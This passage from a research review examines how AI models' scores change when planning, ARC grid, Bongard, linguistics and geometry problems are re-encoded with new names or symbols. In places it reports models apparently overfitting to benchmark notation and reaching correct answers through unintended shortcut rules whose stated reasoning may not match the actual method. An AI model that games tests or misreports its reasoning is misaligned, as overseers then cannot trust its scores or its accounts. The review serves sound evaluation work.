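| 40 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 50 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Random vectors at layer 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. At every layer in the table, the averaged vectors did better than vectors from the vocabulary being tested, as one would expect if averaging removed distracting associations. But the average includes the tested vocabulary, so this result doesn't show transfer to completely new names.

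The gains are small, and the statistical evidence for them is fragile. Both results at layer 20 and the averaged result at layer 40 pass the usual 5% threshold, with p-values between 2.1% and 4.4%. But the tests are one-sided, and a standard correction for running eight of them would lower the threshold to about 0.6%, which none of the results meets. The study's most striking result, an 11-point gain with the original disguise, is the best of four layers for a single vocabulary.

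Other interventions give a mixed picture:

- Subtracting the developed vectors between the 2,000th and 4,000th tokens lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting vectors that belonged to other actions.
- When the researchers replaced QwQ's vectors entirely with ones built from the averages, it did better if each action received its own vector than if they shuffled them. Yet QwQ still had reasonable accuracy when all the actions received one and the same vector, so it could evidently get much of what it needed from elsewhere.
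- Random vectors in the first ten layers improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that the noise disrupted the misleading meanings of the words.
- In a smaller test, injecting the wrong action's vector from layer 30 onwards helped about as much as injecting the right one from the same vocabulary. This makes the gain at layer 40 harder to interpret.

The researchers ran QwQ's base model, the version from before its training in long reasoning, on QwQ's responses. The base model's vectors converged in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. So the ability to adapt a word's representation to its use in a text doesn't come from reasoning training. QwQ's contribution is the long text, in which it tries out the actions and records what they do. This fits the poor results of the ordinary models in the comparison, most of which wrote fewer than 1,500 tokens about each renamed problem.

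It also means that convergence does not show that a model reasoned successfully. The base model's representations converged while it processed reasoning that QwQ had already generated. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B showed the same convergence in its own responses, although it solved only 8% of the renamed problems. Such representations may be necessary for solving a renamed problem, but a model can evidently have them and still fail to find a plan.

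### Renaming a few symbols at a time

The experiments so far replaced all the names together. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026) used a graded re-encoding instead. Its researchers gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing a growing share of the names with meaningless labels:

| Names replaced (%) | Problems solved | Accuracy (%) | 95% confidence interval (%) |
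|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 of 40 | 67.5 | 52.0–79.9 |
| 25 | 25 of 40 | 62.5 | 47.0–75.8 |
| 50 | 19 of 40 | 47.5 | 32.9–62.5 |
| 75 | 15 of 40 | 37.5 | 24.2–53.0 |
| 100 | 16 of 40 | 40.0 | 26.3–55.4 |

Accuracy fell by 27.5 points from no renaming to full renaming, a retention of 59%. No sudden drop pointed to one crucial name, though such a drop would be easy to miss with 40 problems. The model never refused to answer, but it made more mistakes in writing the actions and attempted more actions that the rules did not allow. A plan also counted as wrong if it used an original name such as "stack" instead of the new label, so part of the drop may reflect failures to write the answer in the new encoding.

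Using the same problems at every level is a strength of the study, but the published results don't show which problems the model solved at one level and failed at another. The model solved 11 fewer problems after full renaming. If it lost 11 and gained none, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.001. If it lost 24 and gained 13, the most changes the totals allow, the p-value is about 0.1.

In the same paper, however, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of problems with ordinary names and 35% with new ones on separately generated sets of 40 problems. The researchers have no explanation for this. Because the problems were different, this comparison is weaker evidence about renaming than the graded test. The model's accuracy on ordinary Blocksworld can be 67.5% or 30% depending on the selection of problems, a larger difference than the one renaming made.

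Among the smaller models, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 40% to 0% on these separate sets, while Gemma2-9B fell from 40% to 27.5%. All of the smaller models may have had some help, because the prompt for the renamed version still contained the heading "Blocks planning domain", from which a model could have guessed what the labels stood for.

### Frontier models

Problems with four blocks are now too easy to show much about the best models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains. Some of their Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks, and the longest solutions run to more than 1,000 steps. They gave the models the problems in PDDL, allowed one attempt without any tools, and checked the plans with VAL. For the disguised version, they replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with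 random strings. The updated study includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026:

| Solver | Ordinary names (of 360) | Random strings (of 360) | Δ (points) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 5.3 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 | 94 |
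| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 | 100 |

Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, is a conventional planning program, so renaming cannot affect it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu with ordinary names and almost as many with random strings. These problems were far harder than those GPT-4 had failed to solve three years earlier.

The remaining drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro is only 14 problems, and some of it could be chance because each problem was attempted only once. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld problems with random strings (39 of 45) than with ordinary names (35). Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more tokens on disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so a higher limit might reduce the drop further.

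Like QwQ, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognized the renamed domains. In its written reasoning, it consistently identified four of the eight from their rules alone, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but it never identified the other four. By Corrêa and colleagues' figures, it solved seven fewer problems in each group after the renaming, going from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recalling a familiar domain therefore can't be the main reason for its high retention, because it would then have lost much more accuracy on the domains it didn't recognize.

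This is strong evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro can plan from unfamiliar rules, but random strings are only one way to rename the actions. They were the easiest for QwQ, whose accuracy was far lower with words that suggested gardening or law. A model that plans well with meaningless names might still make mistakes with misleading ones.

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, offer some evidence on misleading names. They tested two recent models on sets of 50 problems from PlanBench, averaging three runs. They also tried a version in which the model translates the problem into PDDL, a conventional planner solves it, and the model can revise its translation up to four times. Accuracies are in per cent:

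| | Deliveries, ordinary names | Deliveries, misleading names | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.3 | 7.3 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with planner | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Misleading names made no visible difference to Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster relative of Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.4's accuracy on the delivery problems fell from 49.3% to 7.3%. These scores are less reliable than VAL's verdicts because another model, GPT-5-mini, judged the plans by comparing them with a reference answer. When it graded GPT-5.4's answers three times, the score for Mystery Blocksworld varied by 6 points and the score for ordinary deliveries by 10. This variation is much too small to explain GPT-5.4's drop on the delivery problems.

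GPT-5.4's low scores probably don't represent its full ability. The smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on PlanBench in the same study, so GPT-5.4 may have been running with little or no reasoning. To get its perfect scores with the planner, GPT-5.4 had to extract the rules, the starting state and the goal from the misleading description and write them down correctly. It could evidently recover the structure of the disguised problems, but without the planner it often failed to find a working plan.

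## Grid puzzles in other symbols and as images

Grid puzzles have no action names from which a model could guess the rules. Their only vocabulary is a set of colours, which a tester can present as digits, punctuation marks or coloured squares without changing the puzzle.

The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle follows its own logic, so nobody can prepare for it. The puzzles require only knowledge that children usually have by the age of four, such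 as what an object is. The original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format.

People see ARC puzzles as coloured squares. Language models usually receive a matrix of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on up to 9 for brown. Here is a very simple puzzle, in which the answer is the colour in the middle of a row:

| Encoding | Row | Answer |
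|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 5 8 | 5 |
| Punctuation marks | & % ~ | % |
| Colours | red, grey, cyan | grey |

The digits are only labels for colours, since grey isn't larger than red. But a solver that reads 2, 5 and 8 may notice that 5 is the second smallest number, a coincidence that disappears in the other two versions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that people find an ARC puzzle far harder when it appears as lists of numbers.

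### Random words and punctuation marks

A language model's ability to solve ARC puzzles partly survived an early test of symbol substitution. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave 800 puzzles to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family. With the puzzles written in digits, it solved 85, more than several programs designed for ARC. They then replaced the digits with random tokens from the model's vocabulary. The model solved 52 puzzles with one such alphabet, in which 0 became "offence", 1 became "Subject" and 9 became "Chromebook". It solved an average of about 44 with five different alphabets.

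That is 51% retention and an accuracy drop of five percentage points. Mirchandani and colleagues conclude that language models have some general ability to continue patterns, regardless of the tokens used. They add that random alphabets may give a better estimate of this ability than digits, since parts of ARC may have been in the model's training data.

They also found that spacing can matter as much as the choice of symbols. An earlier version of ARC in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests, had no spaces between cells, and many models scored close to zero on it. Some tokenizers split "8686" into two tokens, "86" and "86". The model then can't easily detect a rule that swaps neighbouring cells, because each token contains both cells.

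Beger and colleagues tried a similar substitution on a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, in a preliminary experiment. They replaced each digit with a punctuation mark, so that 0 became "!", 1 became "?", 2 became "&" and so on. GPT-5.2 worked at medium reasoning effort on the public evaluation puzzles, 400 from ARC-AGI-1 and 120 from ARC-AGI-2. There were two runs of each version:

| | Digits (%) | Marks (%) | Δ (points) | Retention (%) |
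|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2 | 63.2 | 14.0 | 82 |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8 | 67.1 | 13.7 | 83 |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 75 |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5 | 13.5 | 10.0 | 57 |

On ARC-AGI-1, the drop is more than three times the difference between runs, and with 400 puzzles it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence from ARC-AGI-2 is weaker because the first drop there amounts to about seven puzzles, which could easily be due to chance.

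Beger and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 was trained on ARC puzzles and overfitted to the digits. If so, its usual scores overstate how well it would do on such puzzles in an unfamiliar notation. This is plausible, but the drop could have other causes. In many ARC puzzles black is the background, and the digit 0 suggests emptiness in a way that "!" doesn't. Even a model that had never seen ARC might do worse without this hint. Several of the marks also have meanings in computer code, where "#" often starts a comment and "!" often means "not". A tokenizer may also merge neighbouring marks such as "//" if no spaces separate them. The experiment also used only one mapping.

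Shuffling the ten digits would help separate these explanations. The grids would still be written in digits, but ARC's usual colour code would no longer apply. If accuracy fell as much as it did with punctuation, familiarity with that code would be the most likely cause. If accuracy didn't change, the punctuation marks themselves would more likely explain the earlier drop.

GPT-5.2 kept about four fifths of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 when punctuation marks replaced the digits, so most of its success evidently did not depend on digits. It scored 63% and 67% with punctuation marks, similar to the 64% that people averaged on the same set in an earlier study.

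Other evidence also suggests that models have learned ARC's notation. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs an annual competition on these puzzles, tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues infer that ARC puzzles are well represented in the model's training data.

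Chollet and colleagues describe the result as a new kind of overfitting, in which a model relies on knowledge of a type of puzzle. Official ARC scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the internet, so a model can't have memorized the answers. But the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, and a reasoning model that has trained on enough public puzzles can adapt what it learned to the hidden ones. They can't say whether developers caused this deliberately or how much it raises the scores.

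A symbol test can detect only part of this effect. Replacing the colour code with punctuation marks leaves the layout of the grids and the kinds of transformation unchanged. A model trained on many similar puzzles might have no trouble with the new marks, so its high retention would be little evidence that it can solve other kinds of problem.

### Correct answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues studied the rules that models state for puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The puzzles have the same format as ARC but are meant to be easier for people. The researchers compared the answers and rules of three reasoning models with those of people who took part in an earlier study.

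The researchers sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule intended if it fitted the example grids and used the concept the puzzle was about, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. One researcher classified each rule, a second reviewed the classification, and the team discussed any disagreements. To check how subjective this was, four of them independently classified the same 192 rules. On average, two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.

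In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude Sonnet 4 gave this rule, which the researchers classified as intended. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule happened to fit the examples, so they classified it as unintended rather than incorrect. OpenAI's o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which was incorrect because it did not fit every example.

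Some unintended rules depend on the digits. One ConceptARC puzzle asks for the middle colour, as in the row 2 5 8. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent colours, sort them by number and return the second smallest. This gives 5, the correct answer. Swapping grey (5) with brown (9) changes the row to 2 9 8. The middle colour is now 9, but Claude's rule gives 8, so the rule is not equivariant.

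However, re-encoding the whole puzzle would also change the examples. If sorting no longer fit them, Claude might find a different rule, perhaps the intended one. Its answer would then be correct in both versions, even though it had used a shortcut in the first. So equal accuracy across encodings doesn't prove that the model solved the original puzzle in the intended way.

Other shortcuts work in any set of symbols. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver has to identify the one at the bottom of the stack. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. A partly covered shape often fits this rule, whether the cells contain digits, marks or colours, but the rule would fail if the bottom shape were mostly visible. To expose the shortcut, a tester has to change the arrangement of the shapes rather than the symbols.

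When o3 could run Python code, about 27% of its correct text answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Without Python, the share was 32%. With Python, it was about 27% for Gemini and 19% for Claude. It was about 7% for people.

The size of the gap between people and o3 is uncertain, because about 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the human total for such rules would have been 26%, almost the same as o3's.

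The people also saw pictures, while the models read digits, and people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work with numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but say they are challenging the common assumption that a high score on the digit version proves humanlike abstraction. Their image results offer a partial answer, since 30% of o3's correct answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule when it received pictures. But o3 could use Python to convert the pictures into numbers, so even this comparison isn't quite fair.

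The rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer, but the researchers judged that it described the grid in more than 90% of cases, so it is at least a reasonable guide. When each model attempted 48 of the puzzles three times, only about 55% of its rules received the same classification every time, so the classification percentages describe a model's general tendencies better than its method for any particular puzzle.

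### The same puzzles as images

The models did far worse when they received ConceptARC puzzles as pictures. These are their accuracies in per cent:

| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

Without Python, o3 had a retention of only 7%. Judging by accuracy alone, one might conclude that its abstract reasoning almost disappeared without the digits. The stated rules suggest otherwise. Combining the published figures for correct and incorrect grids shows how often each model found the intended rule when it could use Python:

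| | Intended rule, text (%) | Intended rule, images (%) | Retention of rules (%) | Retention of correct grids (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57 | 40 | 70 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | 24 | 51 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57 | 14 | 25 | 13 |

With images, o3 found the intended rule 70% as often as with text, but produced less than half as many correct grids. On about a fifth of the image puzzles, it stated the intended rule and still produced the wrong grid. Gemini did so almost as often. For Claude, however, the numbers of intended rules and correct grids both fell by more than half.

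Many wrong grids came from misreading the picture. The models got the grid's size wrong, placed objects slightly out of position or matched colours to the wrong digits. Beger and colleagues found signs of such errors in 49% of o3's image puzzles, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Python helped o3 because it let the model recover some of the details with image-processing software. In effect, o3 was translating the puzzle back into its familiar encoding, as QwQ did with renamed planning problems.

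The image test also re-encodes only the question. The models had to write their answers as a matrix of digits in both versions, so with images they had to convert colours into numbers. People drew their answers in a graphical editor and didn't need this step.

Large output grids were a problem in both formats. Counting puzzles often need only a small grid as the answer, and o3 scored 80% on the text versions, compared with 61% for people. Puzzles about cleaning up a pattern require the solver to copy nearly the whole grid without its flaws, and o3 scored 47% on these, compared with 89% for people. At least some of the failures may therefore come from the difficulty of writing out the answer.

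Wang and colleagues designed an experiment to separate perception from reasoning. A model first described each picture without seeing the rest of the puzzle, so the descriptions couldn't reveal the rule. It then solved the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC, a set of small ARC-style grids, and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, a set of puzzles about line drawings.

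The clearest result came from ACRE, in which the solver has to work out which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weak model from 2023, scored 22% alone and 34.5% with its own descriptions. With GPT-4o's descriptions it scored 82.5%, not far below the 93% GPT-4o scored alone. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning when another model described the pictures.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains from a model's own descriptions entirely to better perception. But writing a description also gives the model more text to work with, which can help reasoning. The instructions also directed the model's attention to features such as objects, colours and shapes. Deciding which cells form an object can be an important part of finding the rule in ARC, so it is debatable whether this step counts as perception or abstraction.

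They also read a sample of the models' reasoning and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. On Mini-ARC, 39 of GPT-4o's 44 errors began with misreading a grid, and only 5 began with faulty reasoning. When GPT-4o wrote descriptions first, perception errors fell to 24, but reasoning errors rose to 13. The first count probably missed some reasoning failures because they came after a misread grid, so it makes the models' reasoning look better than it was.

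### Pictures replaced by drawing programs

If pictures are the obstacle, replacing them with text should help. Vaishnav and Tammet (2026) tested this on Bongard-LOGO in *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*. Each problem shows six drawings that follow a hidden rule and six that don't. The solver must decide whether a thirteenth drawing follows the rule, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

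A short program generated each drawing, and the researchers gave these programs to language models in place of the pictures. For example, the instruction "line_normal_1.000-0.500" draws a plain line of length 1 and then continues straight ahead. In free-form problems, the hidden rule is a sequence of strokes. Basic problems combine shapes from a library, and human-designed problems use shapes drawn up by people. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

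| | Free-form | Basic | Human-designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, pictures | 50.2 | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| 12 language models, programs | 78.1 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| Four models that accept images, pictures | 62.6 | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| The same four, programs plus the thirteenth picture | 62.4 | 55.3 | 58.2 |

Vaishnav and Tammet conclude that the main obstacle is how models represent pictures, and that models reason much better when given the structure as symbols. The first two rows, which seem to show a large gain, compare different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash isn't among the 12 models that read the programs. It did no better than guessing on pictures, while GPT-4o scored 62% in the study by Wang and colleagues.

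The gain disappears in the last two rows, which compare the same four models. This comparison is flawed too, because the models received the thirteenth picture along with the programs, which may have distracted them. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 solved 70% and 83% of the free-form problems from programs alone, but only 59% and 70% when they also saw the picture. Programs may well have helped, but the study can't reliably show how much.

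A drawing program also does more than re-encode a picture. Different programs can produce the same drawing, so a program contains information that the picture doesn't, such as the order of the strokes. In the free-form problems, that order is part of the rule, so giving a model the programs comes close to giving it the answer. This may be why the models did best on these problems. On human-designed shapes, the models averaged only 61% even with the exact programs.

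To find out what information the models were using, Vaishnav and Tammet shuffled parts of the problems. They first scrambled the order of the strokes in the thirteenth program. Average accuracy across the nine models tested fell from 79% to 57% on free-form problems, so the models were clearly relying on the order. On basic problems it fell by only about four points.

The researchers then divided the 12 example programs between the two groups at random, which destroyed the evidence for the hidden rule. The nine models still averaged 69% on free-form problems, and the best, Phi-4-Reasoning, scored 87%, although a solver that had to learn the rule from the groups should do little better than guess. Vaishnav and Tammet suggest that the mixed groups contained other regularities that partly fitted the thirteenth drawing. A simpler possibility is that the models answered yes when the thirteenth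 program resembled several of the others, whichever group those were in. Some of their success on the original problems could then be due to matching similar pieces of text, which requires much less abstraction than finding a rule.

### Scores in late 2026

The best models have now almost solved ARC in its usual form. These are some of the November 2026 scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, in per cent:

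| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |

Systems that run offline have also improved quickly. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in this year's competition. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% a year earlier.

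GPT-5.2, the model in the punctuation test, scored only about 23% on ARC-AGI-2 in digits, so its accuracy drop may be a poor guide to how the current models would handle new symbols. The current models' high scores in the usual encoding don't show how they would do in another one either. But they would be well suited to a new symbol test, because they make so few mistakes on the original puzzles that a tester could attribute nearly any additional failure to the re-encoding.

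ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, an earlier version of GPT-6.2, approached them in September. Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of changes to two mechanisms. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. Familiarity with the digit format of the older puzzles can't explain this, because Astra had to discover how each game worked by playing it.

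Astra's score depended heavily on the software that connected it to the games. On the same games, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% when the software kept only the model's own notes between turns, and 98.6% when it also kept the model's hidden reasoning. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2's score of 100% also comes from a set-up that keeps hidden reasoning.

ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, praises Astra's symbolic notes but says the key question is how robust this ability is. One way to test this would be to change the colours and move the controls while keeping the rules the same.

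## Language, mathematics and science problems in equivalent forms

A grid puzzle requires almost no knowledge of the world. In problems about languages, mathematics and science, however, a model may already know the language or the theorem, and can use that knowledge instead of the reasoning the tester wants to measure. A good re-encoding prevents this while keeping everything needed to solve the problem.

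### Swapping the letters of a language

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguises 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives words or sentences in a language that few of the students know, along with English translations. The students need no training in linguistics to work out the grammar from these examples and use it to translate something new. But GPT-5 can already translate Welsh, so an undisguised puzzle about Welsh reveals little about its reasoning.

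Each puzzle is disguised by replacing every letter of its language with another letter from the same puzzle, in both the examples and the answers. The replacements can't be completely random, because they could break patterns that are based on sound. In a puzzle about Turkish, for example, the suffix for "without" has four forms, and the last vowel before it determines which one to use: -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. Speakers make the two vowels in each pair with a similar position of the tongue and lips.

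The pairs may therefore trade places, but the two vowels in a pair must stay together. In this example, e and i become o and u, o and u become ö and ü, ö and ü become a and ı, and a and ı become e and i. The consonants stay the same to keep the example readable:

| Meaning | Turkish | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| without a house | evsiz | ovsuz |
| without salt | tuzsuz | tüzsüz |
| without milk | sütsüz | sıtsız |
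| without a horse | atsız | etsiz |

The disguised words still follow the four rules for the suffix. However, changing only the vowels doesn't disguise the words well, since "etsiz" is a real Turkish word meaning "meatless". In the benchmark, every letter changes unless the puzzle's rules keep it the same.

Suppose a tester swapped only a and e. The suffix -siz would then follow a or i, and -sız would follow e or ı. Each word would still have one counterpart, but the solver would face arbitrary lists of vowels instead of a pattern based on sound. Khouja and colleagues expect this to make the puzzle much harder and possibly unsolvable, so they in effect treat the relations between sounds as part of its structure.

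Re-spelling a puzzle about Somali verbs requires finer distinctions between letters. The solver has to discover that the ending -tay becomes -day after q, c, x or an apostrophe, which all stand for sounds made far back in the mouth or throat. These four may be swapped only with each other, so that they remain a recognizable group. The solver must also discover that l and t merge into sh. The letter l may be swapped with r, w or y, which could play the same role, but t, d, dh and sh stay fixed because no other group of consonants is related in the same way. Vowels are swapped with vowels, and the remaining eight consonants with each other. Khouja and colleagues arrange each group in a random cycle so that every movable letter changes, which allows about 4.4 million spellings of the puzzle.

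The researchers kept the spelling of some words because it gives the solver a fair clue. In a puzzle about Taa, a language of southern Africa, many students began by guessing that "bòkòsè" meant "box". The researchers also replaced the names of languages with "Language X" and removed hints about where people speak them. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the disguised puzzles and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

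### What the models lost

The benchmark has 1,005 original questions and 5,990 disguised ones, with up to six disguised versions of each puzzle. An answer must match the key exactly. The best scores fell from about 59% on the originals to 48% on the disguised versions, or about 81% of the original score. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had the highest score on the disguised questions. It solved 81% of them at the easiest level but only about 31% at the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% on the disguised questions with extended reasoning and 30% without it.

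GPT-5's score fell to 29% when the researchers counted only its worst result among the six disguised versions of each question. They take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle, but the worst of six attempts is nearly always below the average, even when the six problems are identical. Running a single version repeatedly would show how much of the fall comes from the changed spelling.

There is good evidence that the models used their knowledge of the languages. Khouja and colleagues removed the information that a solver needs to work out the grammar, then asked the same questions. On questions that are hard to guess, GPT-4o still answered 7% of the originals correctly, compared with 1% of the disguised versions. For instance, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh. Disguising the puzzles also tended to reduce accuracy more for languages with more speakers, although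 this was statistically clear only at the two hardest levels. The drop was 59 points for the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and 57 for the Italian one.

Knowing a language is different from having memorized the answers to a puzzle. To separate the two, the researchers used five puzzles from the 2025 competition that were not yet online:

| | Original (%) | Disguised (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
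| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25 | 20 | 80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 9 | 56 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 10 | 8 | 80 |

Five puzzles are too few to compare the four models, but all of them lost accuracy on puzzles whose answers they could not have memorized.

Unfamiliar spelling also changes how the text splits into tokens. Khouja and colleagues tested whether this explains the drop in accuracy by putting dashes between the letters, so that Aya 23, a multilingual model, had to read them one at a time. Accuracy did not improve on either the original or the respelled problems, and they conclude that tokenization alone doesn't explain the drop. The dashes did shrink the drop from 3.7 points to 0.6, mainly because accuracy on the originals fell. This would make sense if Aya 23 normally recognized whole words in the originals and the dashes prevented that. But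 Aya 23 never scored above 9%, which is too low for the test to be conclusive.

In another small test, four models received hints that experts had written for the original versions of two puzzles. The hints raised the models' average score on the disguised versions from 66% to 76%. The solution steps evidently still worked in the new spelling, and part of the models' difficulty was finding them.

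### Whether the disguise is harder for people

Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier puzzles, meant for children aged 10 to 14, to 172 adults with university degrees who spoke only English. Each person had up to 45 minutes to work on one puzzle, in either its original or disguised form. The adults averaged 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the disguised versions. Guessing would give about 9%. After adjustment for which puzzle each person received, the estimated drop was 5.8 percentage points (p = 0.059).

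This result is borderline, but it matters for interpreting the models' scores. The participants were unlikely to know Kabyle or Warlpiri, so the disguise probably didn't remove any knowledge they could have used. If their drop is real, the disguise makes the puzzles somewhat harder for reasons unrelated to prior knowledge. The researchers suggest that strange-looking words discourage people, who spent slightly less time on the disguised versions. Knowing English may also have helped with some of the original puzzles. One included the Latin words "populum" and "urbs", which resemble "population" and "urban".

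The paper leaves unclear whether the models lost more than people did, because it gives two sets of figures for the models on these six puzzles. In the main text, the models' average falls from 45% to 37%, so they kept 82% of their original score. In the appendix, it falls from 27.8% to 15.0%, so they kept 54%. People kept 74%, which is between the two. The main text also reports that reasoning models dropped by 5.8 points, about as much as people, so for those models, at least on easy puzzles, the drop is weak evidence of a problem specific to machines.

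### Real and invented names

Names can also prompt a model to recall knowledge that a tester wants to exclude. *SynthWorlds* (2026) builds two collections of documents with the same internal connections, one with real names and one with invented names. Suppose one document gives Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace and another places Warsaw on the Vistula. Working out which river flows through Curie's birthplace then takes two steps. If the second collection renames Curie, Warsaw and the Vistula as Dorla Pim, Hestow and the Urrin, the same two steps lead to the answer, but no model can know it in advance.

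The models answer questions of this kind and navigate from page to page. *SynthWorlds* calls the difference in performance between the two collections the "knowledge advantage gap" and defines it as the boost models get from memorized facts. This gap is an accuracy drop (Δ) for a re-encoding that replaces names.

The gap measures different things depending on whether the model can consult the documents. Nobody could say where Dorla Pim was born without them, so for a model that can't consult them, the gap mostly measures how much it remembers about the real world. If the model can consult them, the gap measures how much memory adds to what it can read. Giving models ways to look up and combine information narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

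Neither gap directly measures poor reasoning, because a person who knows where Curie was born can also skip a step or notice a misread sentence. The score in the invented world is better evidence about reasoning, provided that the new names preserve any clues in the old ones. For example, the University of Warsaw is obviously in Warsaw, so an exact re-encoding would have to make its counterpart's location equally obvious.

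### Geometry in three forms

Testers of mathematical reasoning often change the numbers in a problem. Khouja and colleagues consider such changes less effective than a new spelling, because the questions still resemble ones the model may have seen. A more drastic option is to write the problem in different mathematical terms. *GeoRepEval*, a benchmark from April 2026, poses each geometry problem in Euclidean, coordinate and vector form. An invented example shows what can change between these forms when the question is the area of a triangle:

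| Form | What the solver knows | A short solution |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | The sides are 13, 14 and 15 | Work out that the height above the side of 14 is 12, then take half of 14 × 12 |
| Coordinate | The corners are (0, 0), (14, 0) and (5, 12) | Read off the base and the height, then take half of 14 × 12 |
| Vector | Two sides are the vectors (14, 0) and (5, 12) | Take half of 14 × 12 − 0 × 5 |

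The triangle's area is 84 in all three forms, but only the Euclidean form requires the solver to find the height. The coordinates give the height, as well as the triangle's position, which the side lengths don't determine. If a model did worse on the Euclidean form, the reason might be this extra step rather than the unfamiliar notation.

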